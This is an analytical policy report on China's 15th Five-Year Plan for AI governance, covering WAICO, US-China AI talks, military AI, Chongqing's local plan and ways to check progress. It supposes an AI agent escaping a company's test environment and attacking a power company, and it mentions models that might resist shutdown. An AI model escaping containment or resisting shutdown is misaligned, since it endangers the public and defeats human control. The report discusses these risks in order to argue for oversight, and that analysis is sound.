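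Countries can sign both treaties. Georgia signed the European convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Their texts are compatible because the convention concerns rights and remedies, while the WAICO agreement mainly concerns cooperation.

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025, it signed the Paris AI summit's statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

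### Duties at home and proposals abroad

The Chinese government has rarely tried to export the domestic system that Chapter 14 promises to improve. Its international proposals include that system's general ideas, such as testing and risk grading, but leave out the procedures that give the CAC most of its control.

| Subject | Rules in China | Proposals abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Companies file certain algorithms and AI services with the CAC | No equivalent |
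| Testing | Public chatbots undergo tests before release, many of them for forbidden content | Countries should test AI and manage it according to risk |
| Content | Output must uphold core socialist values | Nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs |
| Emergencies | Operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours | Countries should share information on threats and develop emergency responses |
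| Ethics | Committees review certain projects | Countries should develop ethical norms together |

The proposals in the last column come from the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Box 10. They let each government decide whether to have a register of algorithms or political limits on chatbots. This fits Chinese diplomacy's emphasis on national sovereignty and makes WAICO easier to join, since Brazil and Iran would struggle to agree on what a chatbot may say about their governments.

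China also has a commercial reason for restraint. If 38 countries each copied the Chinese filing system, a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to submit tests and paperwork in all of them. Chinese exporters would gain more from shared technical standards, which let them sell the same product in many markets.

The CAC's rules do not fill the gap abroad, because they would not require a company to file a chatbot it offered only in East Africa. The 2023 Initiative calls on suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. But if a country has no AI law, there may be nobody checking whether the chatbot gives safe medical answers in Swahili.

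China asks for stronger safeguards against loss of control internationally than it requires at home. The 2023 Initiative calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but China does not yet require its own developers to test whether their models would resist shutdown. Such a requirement would make its appeal to other countries more persuasive.

### The 2026 talks with the United States

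The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI since before the Plan. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their written accounts of the meeting, but it was not a treaty, and neither side offered a way to verify it.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be useful even if the two countries agree on little else. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and attacked a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might assume that the US government had ordered the attack. US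 officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help engineers stop the agent.

To work in an emergency, the channel would need named officials available at all hours, an agreed list of incidents to report, and a way to share technical evidence without revealing too much about either side's defences. Regular tests would also matter, because an unanswered call could make suspicions worse.

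Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The phrase fits China's earlier proposals, but it is broad enough to apply to both hospital software and missiles.

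US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a shared text, the two militaries have no common definition of a "decision" or of human involvement. An officer who approves 50 targets in a minute is involved, but may not have had time to judge any of them. The Lima commitment was much narrower because it covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer about who must decide.

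### Military AI

The Plan does not mention human control in its chapters on the armed forces. Chapter 55 calls for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (无人智能作战力量) and of ways to counter them. It also calls for building an "intelligentised military system" (智能化军事体系) and making better use of military data. These forces could include drones, uncrewed boats and ground robots, though the chapter does not list particular weapons.

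Chapter 56 links this build-up to the civilian economy. It calls for a "green channel" through which advanced civilian technology can reach the military, and for closer integration of new productive and combat capabilities. Progress in civilian robotics or AI agents under Chapters 12 and 13 could therefore help the armed forces. The connection makes foreign governments more suspicious of Chinese AI companies, even those that mainly sell consumer products.

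China supports some limits on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" ones, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and evolve beyond human expectations. Many analysts understand the proposal to ban only weapons with all five features. Under that reading, a lethal drone that chose its own targets but could be stopped once started would be allowed.

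China has also stayed out of some wider agreements. At a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons, but China and the United States did not.

The new international bodies are unlikely to fill this gap. The UN panel and Dialogue cover only non-military AI. WAICO also focuses on civilian cooperation, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026) by Vision IAS, an Indian company that prepares candidates for civil service exams. This makes it especially important for Washington and Beijing to discuss military AI directly and put the results in writing.

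### A voice and useful help

The complaint that rich countries have dominated AI governance is well founded. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them, while only the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy were party to all seven.

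WAICO gives such countries a formal vote. It also gives them a chance to chair the Council, because the agreement requires members to consider "equitable geographical distribution" when electing a chairperson. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, was among the foreign leaders who welcomed it for broader reasons, telling the Shanghai conference that it could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

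Some of the help is concrete. According to China Economic Review, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which averages 1,000 a year. If the other 37 founding members shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year, or fewer if more countries took part. This could make a real difference to a small regulator with no AI specialists, but it would do little to change a large country's workforce.

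Open Chinese models are probably more valuable. A university in Ethiopia can download one, adapt it to Amharic and keep using it even if relations with Beijing deteriorate. The university would still need computers and electricity, which are harder to provide. The effect of China's offer will therefore depend partly on whether its plans for computing facilities abroad lead to affordable access.

### Markets, standards and influence

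The Plan is open about China's commercial aims. Chapter 22 encourages AI companies to find new uses for their products overseas, and Chapter 23 calls for promoting the use of Chinese standards abroad. Chapter 14 adds offshore computing facilities and infrastructure for moving data across borders. A government that receives free training on Chinese models may well buy Chinese cloud services later, because its staff will already know how to use them.

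Standards can have a more lasting effect than a single sale. Suppose a health ministry adopts a Chinese standard for connecting AI models to hospital records. Chinese products would work with the system from the start, while other suppliers would have to pay to adapt theirs. Once hospitals had years of records in that format, switching would be expensive.

China also wants political influence. In EUCLERA's translation, the Plan's opening chapter describes a chance to "shape a favorable external environment" and warns of "hegemony and power politics", the usual Chinese criticism of US behaviour. Some Chinese wording has already spread through regional groups. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that the organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran, has called for closer coordination of "development strategies,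 governance rules, and technical standards" in AI. Xi had used almost the same words at a Politburo meeting in April 2025.

The similar wording shows how China can turn a domestic policy phrase into an international one by repeating it in groups where it has influence. But the other members have their own reasons to dislike US dominance, so the similarity does not prove that Beijing controls them.

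Chinese commentators often present a choice between an open China and a closed United States. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises one such analysis, by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which contrasts WAICO with US export controls and exclusive groups. The criticism has some force, since US controls prevent many countries from freely buying advanced chips. But China also has controls. It blocked the takeover of Manus, and Chapter 22 of the plan calls for improving the country's export control system.

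The US government also mixes help with commerce. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies and partners, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Developing countries could benefit if this competition brings them lower prices and more training.

Human rights are a more serious concern. WAICO's members include Russia, Iran, Sudan and Venezuela, whose governments have imprisoned or killed many of their critics. Published accounts of the agreement include no commitment to limit AI surveillance, and its emphasis on sovereignty would make it hard for one member to object to how another used an AI system. WAICO has not yet run any projects that would show whether it will support AI surveillance. It could reduce the danger by refusing to fund police technology and disclosing every project it supports.

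Members can also limit their dependence on China by choosing open models that run on several kinds of chip, asking WAICO to use existing international standards where they are good enough, and insisting on training that covers more than one country's products. Brazil and South Africa have large markets and can bargain for such terms. Laos and Togo, which need the help more, will find it much harder to refuse what China offers.

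## How are the provisions carried out, and how can progress be checked?

Ministries and local governments carry out the Plan through more detailed plans, budgets and evaluations. By the start of December 2026, the party's cyberspace commission had issued a national plan for digital development, and the municipality of Chongqing had issued one for AI. Chongqing set two binding safety targets, but they match thresholds that public chatbots already have to meet. The Plan has no indicator for AI safety, so progress on its governance clauses has to be checked in other ways.

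### From a clause to a task

The clause on lifecycle risk management is worth following because it only commits the government to "promote the establishment of" a management system. Under Chapter 62 of the NPC Standing Committee's text, the authorities divide the Plan's tasks among themselves, and each region and department writes work arrangements specific enough to carry out and assess. The State Council published its division of work for the 12th Plan in 2011. A similar list for the 15th would show whether the CAC, the industry ministry or the science ministry leads on lifecycle risk, or whether they share the task without a lead, in which case each can wait for the others to act.

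Chapter 62 also requires officials to assign firm responsibility for public services, environmental protection and "security safeguards" (安全保障), whereas for industrial development they are mainly to create favourable conditions. A ministry that prefers to move slowly could argue that the looser treatment applies to AI risk management. Although this sounds like a security task, Chapter 14 belongs to the part of the Plan on digital development, and the only indicators listed under "security safeguards" are for grain and energy.

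Officials are supposed to write national special plans, which each cover one field, alongside the main Plan. Those that need approval from the party leadership or the State Council first go to the NDRC, which checks that they fit the Plan. Provincial five-year plans also go to the NDRC. Chapter 62 warns against producing too many plans with too little effect, which suggests that this happens.

The NDRC also presents an annual plan to the legislature in March. Its report for 2026, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), reached delegates on 5 March, the same day as the draft Outline. Annual plans are supposed to carry the Plan's tasks forward and split its main indicators into yearly figures. Lifecycle risk management has no numerical indicator, so it can only appear as a task. The report due in March 2027 will be the first since the Plan's adoption, and a named rule on lifecycle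 risk management, with a date, would be a sign of progress.

Funding is harder to connect to the clause. Under Chapter 62, funds and land follow projects and supervision follows the funds, which suits a data centre better than a regulation. Chapter 13 has a long list of AI uses in Box 10, but Chapter 14 has no box of projects. Regulators mostly need specialists and testing laboratories, and the research on AI safety technology in Box 8 is probably their best route to funding under the Plan.

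The government monitors the Plan and evaluates it twice. Once the party leadership agrees, the mid-term evaluation goes to the NPC Standing Committee and the final one to the full NPC. Auditors and the party's discipline inspectors also supervise the work, and Chapter 62 includes a promise to publish progress promptly.

The head of the NDRC presented the 14th Plan's mid-term evaluation to the Standing Committee in December 2023. On the same timing, the 15th Plan's evaluation would come in late 2028. If the NDRC also presents that one, it would be assessing some of its own work, because it coordinates AI Plus. The evaluation could easily describe AI governance in terms too vague to check, such as "steady progress". Standing Committee members could ask instead for a list of the rules issued under each clause and the tasks not yet started.

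### What the national plans add

The special plan closest to Chapter 14 is the National Informatisation Plan for 2026 to 2030. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body whose office is the CAC, issued it in October 2026. The last two of the ten tasks Xinhua lists are to strengthen security and to strengthen laws and standards. By 2030, cybersecurity should be "strong" and the legal and standards system "more complete". The official summary includes no numerical target for either goal.

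The summary, which Guangming Online republished, also names seven boxes of projects, covering infrastructure, technology, industry, the "development and governance" of an intelligent society, regional cooperation, Chinese companies abroad and cross-border data. Neither security nor law has its own box, and Chapter 14 of the Plan has none either. The CAC is to organise the monitoring and evaluation, so it too will be judging work it is partly responsible for.

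The Informatisation Plan makes the promise of an AI law more credible. Jiemian, a Chinese news site, reported that the plan calls for advancing "foundational legislation" on AI, the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online abuse. This came less than two weeks before an NDRC official used similar language. But inclusion on the list is weak evidence that a law will pass soon, since the long-delayed telecommunications law is on it too.

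Cailian Press, a financial news service, noted that the same plan calls only for stronger legislative research on driverless vehicles. But in August the Standing Committee had already begun reviewing a traffic bill with a chapter on these vehicles. Bills can evidently advance sooner or later than the plan's wording suggests.

Other agencies have published plans that affect AI but have little to do with its safety. The State Council released its education plan in June, as Xinhua reported in *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). The industry ministry released its telecoms plan in September. According to *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026), the telecoms plan calls for a "secure and controllable" industrial system, a phrase that usually concerns supply chains and networks.

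A plan for electronics manufacturing appeared the same month. In China Daily's *Plan strengthens foundations of the digital sector* (2026), two CAICT specialists explain how the plan should supply computing hardware for AI. They want standards that let agents work together and make hardware and software compatible. They do not discuss how to stop connected agents from spreading errors or attacks, although common standards would be a convenient way to address this.

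The National Data Administration, which manages data policy under the NDRC, has an annual and a five-year programme. People's Daily reported in May that the agency's work points for 2026 include six programmes on data for AI and continued work to identify and protect important data. Yicai's November summary of the agency's action plan to 2030 covers data markets, computing, industry, statistics, taxation and skills. The summary includes a digital economy promotion law but no task on AI safety.

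Many agencies now have written reasons to promote AI, while the CAC and a few other bodies do most of the work on its risks. It would be unfair to expect an education or electronics plan to regulate advanced models. But the NDRC's latest account of AI Plus also focuses more on promotion than on risk. CCTV reported on 13 November that the commission will let applications drive innovation, starting with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining, work at heights and disaster relief. The commission will also improve governance rules and "optimise" the regulatory environment, but the specific projects all involve deployment.

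### Chongqing's version

Chongqing, a province-level municipality, issued its AI plan for 2026 to 2030 on 31 July 2026. The plan's headline goals include precise growth targets, but safety governance only has to be "basically" complete. The plan's table of 13 indicators is more informative than these goals.

Chongqing's plan has eleven expected indicators, which measure growth. For instance, the city wants to increase its high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000, its AI companies from 392 to 1,000, and its computing capacity from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops. The two binding indicators are about safety. No more than 5 percent of training data may be illegal information, and at least 90 percent of model output must be acceptable.

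Chongqing's targets are less lopsided than they first appear, since officials must meet the safety figures and are only encouraged to meet the others. But the national standard behind the CAC's filing tests already uses the same two safety thresholds, so Chongqing could meet both safety targets without making any filed chatbot safer.

The table also omits how to measure the indicators. It does not specify which models count, who tests them or whether the 90 percent is an average. If it is, the average could hide one very bad model among nine good ones. The table also has no baseline for 2025. According to a note under the table, the indicators serve only as guidance and policy reference and do not cap market entry. The note was probably meant to reassure companies that growth targets are not quotas, but it applies to the binding indicators too.

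Chapter 7 of the city's plan covers safety and takes up about three of the plan's 39 pages. Much of the chapter turns clauses of the national Plan into local tasks.

| National clause | Chongqing's version |
|---|---|
| Graded management of technology | Strict entry rules and continuous supervision for high-risk uses, lighter treatment for low-risk ones |
| Ethical guidelines | Stronger ethics review and a set of ethical standards |
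| Ownership and responsibility | Explore who owns AI-generated content; improve ways of deciding who is liable |
| Lifecycle risk management | Monitor what models can do, test products by grade and regularly check chips, open-source models and development tools |
| Monitoring and emergency response | Build a "circuit breaker" and "one-click control" into the city's cybersecurity system |

Some of these go further than the national text. The Plan attaches no safety condition to open-source AI, whereas Chongqing wants routine checks of open models. The city also intends to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents and to build a platform that tests how agents make decisions, carry out tasks and cooperate. The platform could cover some of what the CAC's question-and-answer tests miss. "One-click control" comes from TC260's framework, so local officials are drawing on guidance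 that is voluntary for companies.

However, none of the tasks in the table has its own numerical target or deadline. Chapter 7 does not list the high-risk uses, set a pass mark for agents or require a drill of the circuit breaker. It also omits algorithm registration and transparency management, two of the systems named in the national Plan. The first omission is understandable because the central CAC runs algorithm registration. But the city could publish the results from its own testing platforms.

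Government use of AI gets even less attention. Chongqing's list of valuable applications includes "risk analysis of key individuals" (重点人员风险分析), meaning people the authorities have singled out for attention. The safety chapter sets no specific limit on this, and its privacy protections cover users, not people under police surveillance.

Chongqing's coordination group for AI Plus will oversee the work, with a mid-term and a final evaluation. The consultation draft, from the city's development and reform commission, had a separate section on monitoring and evaluation. The final version covers them in a single sentence, along with statistics.

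Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, has drafted a local law that would ban self-driving or medical AI that people cannot effectively stop or override. An inspector could test for this quickly, and a company whose product failed would be breaking the law. Chongqing's plan is broader and already in effect, but it mainly gives tasks to the city's own departments. The two approaches would work well together, with a plan to build the testing laboratories and a law to set the tests that products must pass.

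### The national indicators that touch AI

AI could affect several of the 20 indicators in Chapter 3 of the Plan, most directly the share of GDP from core digital industries. It could also raise labour productivity, research spending and the number of high-value patents per 10,000 people, which is meant to increase from 16 to more than 22. If companies quickly replaced workers with AI, some of the harm might show up in the unemployment rate.

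All five are expected indicators, and none measures AI safety. Research spending would include money for safety research, but nobody could separate it from the rest. The binding indicators cover schooling, the environment, grain and energy. A provincial leader can therefore improve several national figures by promoting AI, and an unsafe model would not lower any of them unless it did enormous economic damage.

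### How targets change what officials do

How much this matters depends on whether officials respond to targets. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005) that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disagreed in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They found no evidence that growth helped officials in the party's top ranks advance, but found that connections to senior leaders and revenue collection did.

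Evidence from pollution control is more relevant here because it shows what happens when the government measures one danger but not another. *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015), by Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao, examines river pollution at provincial borders. Officials had little reason to clean up water that was about to flow into the next province until the central government made certain pollutants count towards promotion. Those pollutants then fell at the borders, but heavy metals, which were not part of the target, did not.

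The same could happen in AI governance. If the CAC counts illegal content, companies and local officials will reduce it, but they may do nothing about a model that helps people break into computer networks, which could be far more harmful.

A target can also improve reported results more than actual ones. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), by Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, examines limits on accidental deaths. From 2004, each province had a "death ceiling", and exceeding it could harm officials' careers. Reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. A target for "serious AI incidents" would create the same temptation to manipulate reports, and an incident inside a company's computers is easier to hide than a mine explosion.

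Independent measurement makes progress easier to check. When China automated its air pollution monitors, reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 percent because the old readings had been too low, as Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). For Chongqing's 90 percent target, the equivalent would be a laboratory outside the city that chose its own questions and tested models without warning.

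These studies concern growth, pollution and accidents, so they can't show how officials will handle AI. But they make it hard to believe that a vague safety goal will get as much attention as a numerical target. Chapter 61 of the Plan seems to address this general problem by calling for officials to have a "correct view" of political achievement and for evaluations that suit different places and jobs. Party leaders could use those evaluations to give AI safety more weight without adding a national indicator.

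### Do regulators need an indicator?

Chinese regulators can act without a numerical target in the Plan. Since March 2026, without relying on such a target, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has extended its filing system to AI on phones, issued binding rules on companion chatbots and acted against more than 14,000 products in one phase of a campaign. Campaigns are also faster than targets, because the CAC can choose a new problem each year and order its local offices to deal with it.

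Campaigns work well for harms that the CAC already considers urgent, but less well for slow technical tasks, because they rely on a burst of effort. For example, before Asia-Pacific leaders met in Beijing in November 2014, the authorities shut factories and took cars off the roads. The sky cleared, but the smog came back after the meeting. Testing models for dangerous abilities requires the same specialists to work every month, even when there is no campaign.

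The CAC also reports how many posts were removed and accounts closed in its campaigns, so its local offices have a reason to look for things they can remove. These counts give them no reason to look for a dangerous model that a company has not released, because it produces no posts.

A single national score for AI safety would probably be a mistake, because officials could manipulate it and the technology would soon make it obsolete. A short list of things outsiders can verify would be more useful, and the table below suggests one for Chapter 14. Some of its tests go beyond the Plan's literal commitments. For example, the government has only said it will "explore" rules on ownership and responsibility, which it could do by holding a seminar. New opinions, pilot schemes and conferences would show activity, but they would not be enough to pass any of these tests.

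| Clause in Chapter 14 | What would show that officials had carried it out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Graded management | A binding list of risk levels, with different duties for each | CAC rules and mandatory standards |
| AI laws and regulations | The first reading of an AI bill, then a vote | NPC Standing Committee agendas |
| Ethical guidelines | The number of projects that expert panels approved, changed and rejected | Industry and science ministry reports |
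| Algorithm registration | The number of rejected applications and the average wait | CAC notices |
| Transparency management | Test results for each filed service | The CAC's public lists |
| Security assessment | Compulsory tests of dangerous abilities and of how agents use tools | New versions of the filing standard; the agent standard |
| Ownership and responsibility | Amended rules on copyright and product liability | State Council regulations and NPC laws |
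| Lifecycle risk management | A binding rule with duties before release, during use and at retirement | CAC rules or a State Council regulation |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response | A duty to report dangerous test results, and a joint drill with published findings | CAC reporting rules and emergency plans |
| Deepfakes, data misuse and leaks | The number of products inspected and the share of offenders who return | Campaign results |
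| International governance framework | The first WAICO Council session and a published budget | WAICO documents |
| Help for the Global South | The number of people trained and of projects still running a year later | WAICO and Foreign Ministry reports |
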